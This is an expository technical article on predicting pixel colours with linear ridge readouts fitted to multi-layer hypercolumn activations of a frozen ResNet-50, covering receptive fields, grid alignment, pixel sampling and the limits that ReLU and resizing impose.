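# Predicting Pixel Colours from the Multi-Layer Activations of a Pretrained Convolutional Network

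## Convolutional networks, their activations and linear prediction

A convolutional neural network analyses an image through successive layers of small filters, each applied at every position. Its classic use is classification, in which it takes in a photograph and outputs a score for each category on a fixed list, such as breeds of dog or types of vehicle. The network has dozens of layers between the photograph and the scores, and each layer produces a large array of intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers often take a network that has already learned to classify, leave its weights unchanged, and study its activations or reuse them for another task. A network used this way is usually called a backbone.

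Training adjusts the weights only to make the category scores right, so it does not directly reward keeping a record of each pixel's colour. Can a weighted sum of the activations still recover those colours, and what would success or failure show about the network's features? The full test would join activations from several depths at each pixel and fit a linear map from them to the original colour. No published study appears to have made this its main experiment. Several experiments come close, but their differences from the full test affect what one can conclude from them.

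### From pixels to feature maps

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the intensity of red, green and blue (RGB). An image 224 pixels on a side therefore has 150,528 numbers. This is the usual input size for ResNet-50, a classification network that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) presented in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They trained it on 1.28 million photographs from the ImageNet collection, sorted into 1,000 categories.

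Its first layer has 64 filters. Each one is a 7×7 square of weights for each of the three colours, 147 weights in all. To apply a filter, the network places the square over a patch of the image, multiplies every pixel value by the weight that falls on it, and adds up the products. Then it shifts the square and repeats the sum. This operation is convolution. In symbols, the output at position p is

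z(p) = Σ_q Σ_k w(q, k) · x(p + q, k) + b

where q runs over the 49 positions in the square, k runs over the three colours, x is the image and b is a constant. The weights determine what gets through. A filter with a single non-zero weight, on the red value at its centre, would simply copy the red of the image. Suppose instead that a filter has positive weights on its left side and matching negative ones on its right, with b at zero. It responds to vertical edges, and over an evenly painted wall its output is zero whatever the colour of the paint.

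Each filter yields one grid of outputs, called a channel. The 64 channels form the layer's feature map, which has a vector of 64 numbers at every grid position. ResNet-50 then rescales each channel by fixed amounts and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. This step loses information, since −3 and −40 both become 0. ReLU also helps make depth useful, because a stack of convolutions with nothing non-linear between them would reduce to one linear map.

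The grids shrink as the image passes through the network. The first layer's filters move two pixels at a time, so the output grid is 112×112. Max pooling then keeps only the largest value in each 3×3 window, again moving in steps of two, which leaves a 56×56 grid and discards each value's position within its window. The stride of a feature map is the number of image pixels between neighbouring grid positions. Because the steps multiply, the stride is 2 after the first convolution and 4 after the pooling.

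The rest of ResNet-50 consists of 16 blocks of small convolutions, grouped in four stages. Each block adds its result to its own input and then applies a ReLU. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced these shortcuts to make very deep networks easier to train, but they also let a signal pass through several layers with little change. At the end, the network averages each channel over its final 7×7 grid, and one last layer turns these 2,048 averages into 1,000 category scores.

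The grids and channels below come from the published architecture. The last two columns are calculations.

| Feature map | Grid | Channels | Stride | Receptive field (pixels across) | Activations in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112×112 | 64 | 2 | 7 | 802,816 |
| First stage of blocks | 56×56 | 256 | 4 | 35 | 802,816 |
| Second stage | 28×28 | 512 | 8 | 99 | 401,408 |
| Third stage | 14×14 | 1,024 | 16 | 291 | 200,704 |
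| Fourth stage | 7×7 | 2,048 | 32 | 483 | 100,352 |

The first feature map holds more than five times as many numbers as the image. Only the last holds fewer than the image, with 2,048 at each position for a 32×32 square of pixels with 3,072 colour values. The number of activations therefore gives no reason to expect much loss of colour information until late in the network, but a layer with enough activations to hold the colours may still not preserve them.

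### How far each activation reaches

The receptive field in the table is the region of the image that can affect a given activation. In the first layer it is just the 7×7 patch under the filter. A unit in a later layer combines several neighbouring units, each with a patch of its own, so the region grows with depth. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width for a plain chain of layers as

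r = 1 + Σ_l (k_l − 1) · s_1 · s_2 · … · s_(l−1)

where k_l is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer l and s_l is its step. For ResNet-50 the first convolution gives 1 + 6 = 7. The pooling window is three wide and its inputs lie two pixels apart, which adds 4. Three 3×3 convolutions on a grid with stride 4 then add 8 each, and the total at the end of the first stage is 35. Carried to the last stage (with each stage's step placed in its opening 1×1 convolution), the sum comes to 483 pixels, the figure that Araujo and colleagues list. This is more than twice the width of the image. In principle, then, every activation in the last feature map can depend on every pixel.

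In practice, a unit depends very unevenly on the pixels in its receptive field. A pixel at the centre can influence the unit through many more paths than a pixel at the edge. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured how much a unit's output changes when each pixel changes slightly, and found that the influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the width of this curve grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers. In a residual network they trained to label street scenes, the full field was 505 pixels across, but the area with substantial influence had a diameter of about 100 pixels before training and about 150 after.

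Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that deep layers may keep more information about position than researchers had assumed. It does not show that pixel colours can be recovered, because a pixel can strongly influence an activation and its effect can still be impossible to separate from those of its neighbours.

### Why colour might be lost

Studies of what the layers respond to suggest a simple division, in which early layers carry precise information about location and late layers about category. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, projected the strongest activations of a five-layer convolutional stack back into pixel space. The second layer responded to corners and to edges joined with colours, the third to textures, the fourth to features such as dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to entire objects in varying poses.

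Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, took a trained ResNet-50 and fitted a separate linear classifier to the activations at each depth to predict the ImageNet category. The error rate was 99% on raw pixels, 94% after the first block and 31% after the last. The later layers put information about the category into a form that a linear classifier can use. They cannot have added any, because their only input comes from the earlier layers.

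Early layers locate features more precisely than later ones. Hariharan, Arbeláez and colleagues (2014) point out in *Hypercolumns for Object Segmentation and Fine-grained Localization* that an early unit that detects bars may locate a bar exactly but cannot distinguish a horse's leg from a tree trunk. They describe the last layer as the most sensitive to category and the most invariant to pose, lighting and exact location, meaning that its activations change least when those things change. To combine the strengths of different layers, they stacked the activations of several layers at each pixel into one long vector, the hypercolumn.

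One might therefore expect a good classifier to discard colour and position. In *Persistent Evidence of Local Image Properties in Generic ConvNets*, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) state the expectation that training on object classes should make class information explicit and disregard everything else. *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites work on a possible mechanism for this in the final layer, "neural collapse", in which the activations for all images of a class move closer to their common mean and structural details disappear.

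The weak point in this reasoning is that training penalises wrong answers, so a network is not penalised for keeping detail that does not make its answers worse. Colour is also often useful for naming objects. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) changed a red apple in a photograph to green and to blue. They concluded from the class scores of AlexNet, an earlier and shallower classifier, that colour can matter a great deal to classification.

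There is also direct evidence that abstraction and detail can coexist. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) corrupted the activations of a classifier called VGG19 with noise, then recovered images by searching for inputs whose activations matched the corrupted ones. In the lower layers, the recovered images still correlated with the originals at 0.9 or better when the correlation between corrupted and clean activations had fallen to 0.3. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks*, a comparison of macaque and artificial vision, found units in the top layers of deep networks that respond to orientation, a basic visual property. Neither finding settles whether the top layers retain colour, because the first concerns lower layers and the second concerns orientation, but they make it unsafe to assume the answer.

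### Linear readouts and ridge regression

A linear readout predicts a quantity from activations f₁ to f_d by a weighted sum plus a constant:

ŷ = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_d f_d + b

Predicting a pixel's colour takes three of these linear models, one each for red, green and blue. The backbone stays fixed, and only the weights w and the constant b are fitted. Razavian and colleagues chose a linear model because it is weak. It can predict a quantity well only if the activations already hold that quantity in an accessible form, whereas a far more capable predictor might succeed through its own computation.

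The obvious way to fit the weights is least squares, which makes the sum of squared errors over a set of examples as small as possible. With thousands of activations, many of them near-copies of one another, this tends to go wrong: the fit can assign huge weights of opposite sign that cancel neatly on the examples at hand and badly on new ones. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the size of the weights. It minimises

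Σ_i (y_i − w·f_i − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where y_i is the true value for example i, f_i is its vector of activations, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution has a closed form. If the matrix X has one row of activations per example, and each column has had its mean subtracted, then

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

with I the identity matrix and b the mean of the targets. Take a single activation with the values −1, 0 and 1 and targets of −2, 0 and 2. The formula gives w = 4 / (2 + λ), so the weight is 2 with no penalty, 1 with λ = 2, and close to zero when λ is very large, at which point the readout predicts the mean for everything.

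Razavian and colleagues chose λ by four-fold cross-validation. They split the training examples into four parts, fitted on three and scored on the fourth, rotated the parts, and kept the λ with the best average score. The final score has to come from images that were not used to fit the readout or choose λ, because a readout with enough inputs can fit almost anything. In their colour experiment, they fitted the readouts on 49,000 ImageNet photographs and tested them on another 1,000. The inputs were the 4,096 activations of one late layer of AlexNet, which describe the whole image at once, and the targets were the colours of a version shrunk to 46×46 pixels. That took 6,348 separate regressions, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Alain and Bengio warn that a probe's measurements become meaningless once it overfits, and they note that some early layers of another network, Inception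 v3, have a few million activations each.

A common score for such predictions is R², the share of the target's variance that the prediction accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the mean of the true values. Suppose three test pixels have red values of 50, 100 and 150. Their mean is 100, and the squared distances from it add up to 5,000. Predictions of 60, 100 and 130 are off by 10, 0 and 20, so the squared errors add up to 500 and R² is 1 − 500/5,000 = 0.9. Predicting 100 for all three gives an R² of 0. Predicting 150, 100 and 50, the true values in reverse order, gives −3. R² can be negative on test data, which means that predicting the mean would have been more accurate.

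### Recoverable, linearly recoverable, used

A good score can lead people to confuse three claims: that the colour can be recovered from the activations, that it can be recovered linearly, and that the network uses it. The first requires only that some procedure, however elaborate, can recover the colour. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a second, non-linear network to do this, and it restored the colour of their altered apples even from AlexNet's class scores. Linear recovery is a stricter requirement, because a weighted sum of the activations has to be enough. Razavian and colleagues achieved this approximately, with a mean absolute error of 0.12 in the predicted colour values. A poor linear score does not show that the colour information is gone, although Belinkov (2021) observes in *Probing Classifiers* that people often read low scores that way. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability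 in Vision Encoders* (2026) cautions that its own linear probes measure only what is linearly accessible. Neither kind of recovery shows that the network uses the colour, which is a causal claim. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend testing such claims by removing or changing the information and checking whether later computations change as expected. Without such a test, the colour might be what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information, which remains in the activations from earlier processing although no later step uses it.

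## How a multi-layer pixel readout is built and fitted

A pixel readout needs one vector of activations for every pixel, but the feature maps of a network like ResNet-50 differ in size and are all coarser than the image. The hypercolumn gets around this mismatch. As Hariharan and colleagues define it, a pixel's hypercolumn consists of the outputs of all units above that pixel, at all layers. It is not obvious which unit lies "above" a pixel when one grid position stands for a 32×32 square of pixels, so they enlarge each feature map to a common grid by bilinear interpolation. This takes the four grid positions nearest to the pixel and averages their activations, giving more weight to the closer ones. If F_k is the vector of activations at grid position k, the resized vector at pixel i is

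f_i = Σ_k α_ik F_k

The weights α_ik depend only on where the pixel lies between the grid positions. They add up to 1, and at most four of them are above zero. The hypercolumn at pixel i consists of the resized vectors from the chosen layers, joined end to end. Neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, so Hariharan and colleagues use only a few. In one example, they take 256 channels from an early layer of AlexNet, 384 from a middle layer and 4,096 from a late one, for a total of 4,736 numbers per pixel.

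They borrowed the name from research on the visual cortex, where cells that prefer edges of the same orientation lie in columns perpendicular to the surface. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of that research, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel introduced the term "hypercolumn" in 1974 for a block of cortex with columns for every orientation, plus one column dominated by the left eye and one by the right. The analogy is loose, because the artificial version also includes units from late layers that respond to whole objects.

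Hariharan and colleagues wanted to find the exact outlines and parts of objects. In one test, they outlined objects using AlexNet features and counted an outline as correct only if it overlapped the true one by a required amount. With the last layer's features alone, average precision was 44.0 at a required overlap of 50% and 16.3 at 70%. Hypercolumns raised these scores to 49.1 and 29.1. The larger gain at 70% is consistent with earlier layers supplying precise location.

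### The procedure

A pixel readout instead uses the same vectors to predict the pixel's colour. The steps for ResNet-50 are as follows.

1. Choose the layers. The first convolution and the four stages have 3,904 channels in all.
2. Run each training image through the frozen backbone and keep the five feature maps. Take the target colours from the image after cropping and resizing, exactly as the network receives it.
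3. Pick a random set of pixels in each image, interpolate every feature map at those pixels, and concatenate the results. Each pixel gives one row of 3,904 numbers.
4. Standardise each channel by subtracting its mean over the training pixels and dividing by its standard deviation.
5. Fit a ridge regression for red, green and blue, and choose the penalty λ on a separate set of images.
6. Predict the colours of pixels in new images, using the means and standard deviations from the training set.

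The data has to be split into training and test sets by image. Neighbouring pixels have almost the same late activations and often the same colour, so splitting the pixels at random would put near-copies of training examples in the test set.

In pseudocode, with pixel coordinates that start at 0 and Z' for the transpose of Z:

```
for each training image x:
    maps = backbone(x)                  # weights stay fixed
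    for each sampled pixel p of x:
        h = concatenate(bilinear(F, p / stride(F)) for F in maps)
        append h to X, and the colour x[p] to Y

mu, sigma = mean and standard deviation of each column of X
Z = (X - mu) / sigma
b = mean of each column of Y
W = solve(Z'Z + lambda * I, Z'(Y - b))

predict(h) = W'((h - mu) / sigma) + b
```

The matrix Z'Z has 3,904 × 3,904 entries, about 15 million, regardless of the number of pixels used. A program can therefore add up the necessary products image by image without holding all of X in memory.

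Standardising the channels can affect which layers the readout uses. Suppose one channel typically varies by 10 and another by 0.1, and each could account for the same change in red. The second channel needs a weight 100 times as large, and because ridge regression penalises the square of the weight, its penalty is 10,000 times as large. Without standardising, the fit would favour the first channel simply because of its scale.

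Scale causes a different problem when gradient descent fits the weights in many small steps. *PixelNet* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) trained linear predictors this way on hypercolumns from VGG-16, a classifier with 13 convolutional layers, to label every pixel with an object category. The overlap between predicted and true regions was 3.6% with raw activations and 62.4% with normalised ones. Exact least squares without a penalty would not have this problem, because multiplying a channel by ten just divides its weight by ten.

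Larsson, Maire and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Learning Representations for Automatic Colorization*, used a coarser correction for a network that adds colour to greyscale photographs. They multiplied each layer's activations by a single factor that brought their mean square to about 1, and divided the next layer's weights by the same factor so that the network's output did not change. This gives the layers similar scales but preserves the differences in scale between channels within a layer, so a ridge readout would still penalise weak channels more than strong ones.

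### Weighting first and resizing afterwards

The full set of hypercolumns for a 224×224 image, at 3,904 channels per pixel, contains 196 million numbers and takes about 780 MB of memory at 32 bits per number. Only 2.3 million numbers, about 9 MB, are in the five original feature maps, and the rest are weighted averages of these.

A linear readout can avoid the expansion. Split its weights into one block per layer, so that W⁽ʲ⁾ holds the weights for layer j, with three columns for the three colours. The prediction at pixel i is

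ŷ_i = b + Σ_j W⁽ʲ⁾ᵀ f_i⁽ʲ⁾

Substituting the formula for bilinear interpolation gives

ŷ_i = b + Σ_j W⁽ʲ⁾ᵀ Σ_k α_ik⁽ʲ⁾ F_k⁽ʲ⁾ = b + Σ_j Σ_k α_ik⁽ʲ⁾ (W⁽ʲ⁾ᵀ F_k⁽ʲ⁾)

In the last expression, the weights act on the original feature map before any resizing. Applying the same weights at every grid position is a 1×1 convolution, whose filter covers one position. So the readout can reduce each feature map to three channels, then enlarge the small maps and add all the maps together. Enlarging the maps first would give the same result, because the weights combine channels at one position, interpolation combines positions within one channel, and both operations are linear.

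In a two-channel example, interpolating and weighting give the same result in either order. The activations are (2, 1) at one grid position and (6, 3) at the next, and the pixel lies a quarter of the way from the first to the second. The readout's weights are 10 and −4. Interpolating first gives (3, 1.5), and the weighted sum is 30 − 6 = 24. Weighting first gives 16 and 48, and a quarter of the way from 16 to 48 is also 24.

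For ResNet-50, the five three-channel maps contain 50,127 numbers in total before resizing, which take up 0.2 MB. The multiplications by readout weights fall from 588 million to 7 million per image. The readout has 3,904 weights and a constant for each colour, or 11,715 parameters in total. The shortcut still works with standardisation, because one can divide each weight by its channel's standard deviation and absorb the means into the constant. It would not work with a non-linear step after the resizing, or if each pixel's hypercolumn were rescaled to a fixed length.

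The saving applies to prediction and to fitting by gradient descent. The closed-form fit in the pseudocode still needs complete hypercolumns, though only at the sampled pixels. The identity also means that the readout's output is the sum of five colour images, one from each layer. The last stage contributes a 7×7 image enlarged to 224×224, so any finer detail has to come from the other layers.

Hariharan and colleagues also tried replacing the 1×1 convolution with wider filters, so that the prediction at a pixel could use neighbouring grid positions. For an early layer they used a 3×3 neighbourhood. A pixel readout changed in the same way would still be linear, but it would have nine times as many weights for that layer, and some of its accuracy might come from combining neighbouring activations rather than from the activations at the pixel.

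### Before or after the ReLU, with or without the image

Each stage of ResNet-50 ends in a ReLU, and one can record the activations just before or just after it. In *ESRGAN*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2018) trained a network to sharpen low-resolution photographs, comparing its output with the original photograph through the activations of VGG19. For a picture of a baboon, only 11.17% of the units in a late layer were active after the ReLU. Matching activations after the ReLU also gave images whose brightness was inconsistent with the originals, so they switched to the values before it. Brightness is a large part of what a pixel readout has to predict, but the size of the effect on a readout is unknown because *ESRGAN* used the activations as a training signal and did not fit a readout to them.

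The order of ReLU and resizing matters too. If two neighbouring activations are −2 and 4, applying the ReLU first gives 0 and 4, which interpolate to 2 at a pixel halfway between them. Interpolating first gives 1, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Only the first order uses values that the network itself computes.

A more basic mistake is to include the image in the hypercolumn. In a pixel readout, the input contains the colours that the readout should predict. A weight of 1 on the input's red channel and 0 on everything else predicts red perfectly, so R² is 1 whatever the network has learned. Larsson and colleagues could include their input because it was greyscale and the target was colour, so copying it could not solve the task. Their hypercolumn has 12,417 channels: 4,224 from the convolutional layers of VGG-16, 8,192 from two later layers, and one for the input. Software that collects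 "all layers" may treat the input as layer zero, so a perfect score is a good reason to check the list of channels.

### Lining up the grids

Resizing can also put activations in the wrong place. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* gives a formula for the centre of the image region that feeds each activation. When every filter has an odd width k and the layer adds (k − 1)/2 rows of padding on each side, the centres lie at pixels 0, S, 2S and so on, where S is the stride. For the last stage of ResNet-50, they lie at 0, 32, 64, ..., 192.

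Standard resizing functions do not use these positions. PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.interpolate*, from a widely used software library, has a setting called align_corners. By default it is off, and the function treats grid positions as squares that tile the image. The first square of the last stage covers pixels 0 to 31, and its centre is at 15.5, although the centre of the receptive field is at 0. With the setting on, the function matches the centres of the corner squares instead. The first activation then lands correctly at pixel 0, but the last one lands at 223 when it belongs at 192. The resulting errors for a 224-pixel image can be calculated for each layer:

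| Feature map | Stride | Error with align_corners off (pixels) | Error at the far edge with align_corners on (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| First stage | 4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Second stage | 8 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Third stage | 16 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Fourth stage | 32 | 15.5 | 31 |

Since the error differs between layers, the hypercolumn at one pixel combines activations centred on several different points. This hardly matters in a smooth region, because nearby pixels have similar colours. At the edge of a red car, the misalignment could pair the car's colour with activations centred on the road, which would lower the readout's score for a reason unrelated to the network's features.

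The pseudocode avoids the problem by dividing the pixel's coordinates by the stride, which puts each activation at the centre of its receptive field. Pixels beyond the last centre have no grid position on their far side, so they take the value of the last position. Using 225×225 images also solves the problem. The five grids are then 113, 57, 29, 15 and 8 positions wide, and they line up exactly with align_corners on.

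The same image size also fixes a problem with padding. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) shows that ResNets apply padding unevenly to 224-pixel images. Wherever the network shrinks the grid, its filters cover the zeros at the top and left but not those at the bottom and right. Sizes that are one more than a multiple of 32 avoid this. Retraining ResNet-50 at 225 pixels raised its ImageNet accuracy from 75.65% to 76.01% and made its lopsided average filters much more symmetrical. A readout on an existing network also gets the better alignment at 225 pixels, but the filters keep any asymmetry they learned at 224.

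### How many pixels, and from how many images

One image of 224×224 pixels offers 50,176 training rows, but they are far from independent. A patch of sky may supply thousands of almost identical rows. According to a formula from survey statistics, m observations from the same group, with correlation ρ between any two, estimate a mean as precisely as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent observations. If the correlation between pixels of the same image is 0.1, 128 pixels are equivalent to 9.3 independent ones, 2,000 to just under 10, and all 50,176 to 10.0. A regression with thousands of weights is more complicated than a mean, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest why adding images helps more than adding pixels from the same image.

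Experiments on other targets gave similar results. Bansal and colleagues trained on five images at a time, using either every pixel or a random 2,000 (about 4%) from each image. The overlap score for object categories was 44.4% with all pixels and 44.6% with the sample. For the orientation of surfaces in indoor scenes, the mean error was 25.6 degrees with all pixels and 25.7 with the sample. They also compared, under a fixed memory budget, 40,000 pixels from one image per step with 2,000 pixels from each of five. After 10,000 steps, the overlap score was 7.9% with one image and 38.4% with five, even though the single image supplied four times as many pixels.

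Sampling also saves memory if the program builds hypercolumns only for the sampled pixels. Bansal and colleagues interpolate only at those pixels, using the four nearest grid positions for each. Larsson and colleagues do the same with 128 pixels per image, which cuts the memory for hypercolumns from 1.7 GB to 13 MB. With the 3,904 channels of ResNet-50, hypercolumns for 2,000 pixels take about 31 MB.

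The coarse layers set a minimum number of images for the fit. The last stage has a 7×7 grid, so its resized activations at every pixel of an image are averages of the same 49 vectors. Each image therefore provides at most 49 independent examples for fitting that stage's 2,048 weights, no matter how many pixels are sampled. With fewer than 42 images, least squares has no unique solution for these weights, so the ridge penalty is needed to select one.

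Very small training sets can still need more pixels per image. Dietlmeier, Ganepola and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble Learning with Sparse Hypercolumns*, used a frozen VGG-16 to outline tumours in brain scans. With two training images, a linear classifier's Dice score, which measures overlap from 0 to 1, was 0.11 when it learned from 1% of the pixels and 0.45 when it learned from 10%. With 20 images, the scores were 0.61 and 0.66. The rarity of tumour pixels probably explains the low score with two images. Methods that found almost no tumour still labelled 98% of pixels correctly, so tumours must cover about 2% of a scan. Each sample kept that proportion, so 1% of two images would include only about 20 tumour pixels. A colour readout doesn't have this shortage because every pixel has a colour, although strongly saturated colours may be scarce. If they are sampled more often for training,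 the test pixels should still come at their natural frequency, or the score will describe an unusual set of images.

### One readout for all positions

The readout described so far uses the same 11,715 parameters at every pixel. Razavian and colleagues could not share weights across pixels, because a shared readout of their single whole-image vector would have predicted the same colour everywhere. Their separate regressions have about 26 million parameters in total, and can also learn which colours are typical of each position in the image. For example, if the tops of photographs are often blue, the constant terms in the regressions for the top rows can capture that.

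Hariharan and colleagues used a coarse grid of classifiers, a compromise between one classifier for the whole box and a separate one at each of its 50×50 locations. They argued that what a pixel's appearance means depends on its location. Inside a box around a person, something that resembles a nose probably belongs to the person if it is near the top and to the background if it is near the bottom. Adding the pixel's coordinates to the features did not help, and the classifiers gave them almost no weight. A separate classifier at each location would have had too little training data. They therefore trained each classifier in the grid on the pixels in its own part of the box and interpolated between the outputs. A 5×5 grid did as well as a 10×10 one, while a single shared classifier scored 2.4 points lower at the 70% overlap requirement.

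For studying the network's features, the shared readout is the better choice even if it scores a little lower. It has no weights reserved for particular positions, so its success has to come from the activations. The activations can still contain some information about position. Alsallakh and colleagues fed a blank image to a traffic-light detector and found that its activations differed near the borders, with the effect spreading inwards in later layers. This happened because the zeros used for padding differ from the values in the rest of the feature map. A shared readout could learn to use these differences, and an easy way to check is to compare its errors near the border with those in the middle.

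A small neural network can also replace the weighted sum. Bansal and colleagues, who had thousands of training images, used three layers of 4,096 units. This raised the overlap score for object categories from the linear predictor's 62.4% to 67.4% and reduced the mean error for surface orientation from 22.5 to 19.8 degrees. Dietlmeier and colleagues had only 20 brain scans and got their best result from logistic regression, a linear classifier, which scored 0.66 against 0.61 for a non-linear one on the same hypercolumns. A non-linear readout of colour would probably do better than a linear one with enough data, but part of the improvement would reflect what the extra layers had learned to compute. The non-linear score is therefore most useful as a supplement to the linear one.

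Bansal and colleagues also kept training the backbone along with the new layers, as did Larsson and colleagues with their colourisation network, so their scores describe features that had adapted to the new task. A pixel readout has to keep the backbone's weights fixed. If the colour error could change them, the early filters might learn to pass red, green and blue straight through, and the score would no longer describe the network that was trained to classify.

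## What resizing and rectification allow a linear readout to recover

The backbone's architecture limits which images even a perfectly fitted readout can produce. The first filters add many pixel values together, the ReLU replaces negative sums with zero (rectification), and on the coarse grids the readout must predict many pixels from a few activations. Deriving each step's effect on colour gives an upper limit on the readout's score and shows that a prediction can score well without any fine detail.

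### Opposite filters restore the sign

A filter that subtracts a pixel's green value from its red value outputs 0.5 for a reddish pixel with RGB values (0.8, 0.3, 0.1) and −0.4 for a greenish pixel with RGB values (0.2, 0.6, 0.1). The ReLU leaves the 0.5 unchanged and replaces the −0.4 with 0. Any pixel with at least as much green as red also gives 0, so this activation alone cannot show how green the second pixel was.

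Now suppose that the layer also has the opposite filter, green minus red:

| Pixel | Red minus green, a | ReLU(a) | ReLU(−a) | ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.2, 0.6, 0.1) | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The last column equals the signed value for every a. When a is positive, the first activation is a and the second is zero. When a is negative, the first is zero and the second is −a, so the difference is again a. A linear readout can compute this difference by giving the two channels weights of equal size and opposite sign. If one filter is twice as strong as the other, its channel needs half the weight.

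The identity is exact only if the constants that the network adds before the ReLU are also opposite. Abel and Ullman (2026), in *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint*, use pairs with a threshold θ, where one channel outputs max(a − θ, 0) and the other max(−a − θ, 0). With θ = 0.1, subtracting the second channel from the first gives 0.4 and −0.3 for the two pixels in the table, and a pixel whose red and green differ by 0.1 or less gives zero in both channels. If the network instead adds a positive constant of 0.5 to the red-minus-green filter, the activations are 1.0 and 0.1, so the single filter preserves both values without a partner. An unpaired filter therefore loses only values that are still below zero after the network adds the constant.

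Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, looked for pairs of opposite filters in AlexNet. They matched each filter with the one in the same layer that pointed most nearly the opposite way, and computed the cosine similarity of the two, which is −1 for exact opposites and 0 for unrelated filters. In the first layer, the similarities were clearly negative, while those of random filters were only slightly below zero. The gap shrank with each layer up to the fifth.

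Shang and colleagues suspected that training produces the pairs because the ReLU would otherwise delete half of each filter's output. To test this, they gave every filter in the first four layers of another ImageNet classifier both outputs, ReLU(a) and ReLU(−a). The pairs disappeared, and the new filters were no more opposed to one another than random ones. Classification error fell from 41.8% to 39.8%. Extending the change to nine layers gave 40.2%, and to all layers 40.9%, which fits the finding that pairs occur mainly in early layers. This is good evidence that early layers keep both signs because classification benefits from them. In later layers, where opposites are rarer, a readout has to approximate the missing negative values from other channels.

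Later work supports the finding but extends it only a little. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes the first layer of vision networks as mostly colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a particular width and orientation. The Gabor filters almost always come in pairs, each filter with its negative. That observation is only about the Gabor filters, though, and the colour-contrast detectors matter more for a pixel readout. Abel and Ullman build such pairs into their network, modelling them on cells in the retina that respond separately to increases and decreases in light. Their network did substantially better than comparable standard ones on Tiny ImageNet, a small classification benchmark. This suggests that pairs are useful for classification, but it doesn't show how many an ordinary network learns.

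### Why a mixed patch still gives away its centre

A readout that recovers a filter's signed output recovers only a weighted sum of pixel values. Each first-layer filter of ResNet-50 combines the 147 values in an image patch, so the 64 filters give at most 64 independent equations for 147 unknowns. The patch can therefore change in at least 83 independent ways without changing the 64 outputs.

The readout needs only the three values at the centre. It could recover the central red value exactly if some weighted sum of the filters had a weight of 1 on that value and 0 on the other 146. There is no reason to expect classification training to produce such a combination. Interpolation doesn't help, because the averaged vector still has 64 numbers.

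The estimate still works because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Randono (2025) measured this in *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* on STL10, a varied collection of photographs, after converting them to greyscale at 96×96 pixels. The correlation between two pixels was highest for immediate neighbours and fell with distance, in much the same way in all directions and in all parts of the image.

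To see how much this helps, suppose that some combination of filters gives the average of the 49 red values in the patch, and that any two of those values have correlation ρ. If the readout uses the average as its prediction for the centre, then

R² = (1 + 48ρ) / 49

The formula gives 0.95 for ρ = 0.95, 0.51 for ρ = 0.5, and 0.02 for unrelated pixels. It is only a rough guide because real correlations depend on distance, but it shows that the readout can do very well in a smooth region without separating the centre from its surroundings. At an edge, the same average would mix the colours of both sides.

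A linear readout may fail to recover the colour of even a smooth patch if the filters cancel uniform colour. Over a patch of a single colour, a filter's output depends only on that colour and the sums of the filter's red, green and blue weights. The outputs of three filters whose sums are linearly independent determine the colour completely. But suppose a layer has only two kinds of filter, one with sums of (1, −1, 0) and the other with (−0.5, −0.5, 1). The colours (0.8, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.4, 0.2) both give 0.5 and −0.45, because they differ only by 0.1 in every channel. Such a layer would preserve the differences between red, green and blue but lose the overall brightness. A first layer full of contrast detectors might come close to this, so brightness is not necessarily easy to predict.

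Mixing is less of a problem in VGG-16. Each of its 64 first-layer filters combines the 27 values in a 3×3 colour patch. If at least 27 of the filters are linearly independent and the ReLU does not discard the signs of their outputs, a linear readout can recover every value in the patch, including those of the centre pixel.

### How many values the output can have

The coarse grids impose a stricter limit. Since a readout can apply its weights before the resizing, each feature map contributes just one number per grid position and colour, regardless of how many channels it has. For ResNet-50 that makes

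112² + 56² + 28² + 14² + 7² = 16,709

numbers per colour, for an image with 50,176 pixels. A predicted image can therefore have at most 16,709 free values in each colour, a third of what it would need to match an arbitrary picture.

The true number is lower still if the readout places activations at the centres of their receptive fields. Each position in a coarse map then coincides with a position in every finer map. Between its own positions, the coarse map varies linearly along rows and columns, so the 112×112 grid can reproduce it exactly. The five maps together can therefore produce only the images that the finest map could produce alone. These images have 12,544 free values per colour, or one for every four pixels. Adding late layers to the hypercolumn does not raise the limit on the predicted image's sharpness, but it can still improve the score because their channels may help the readout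 predict better values.

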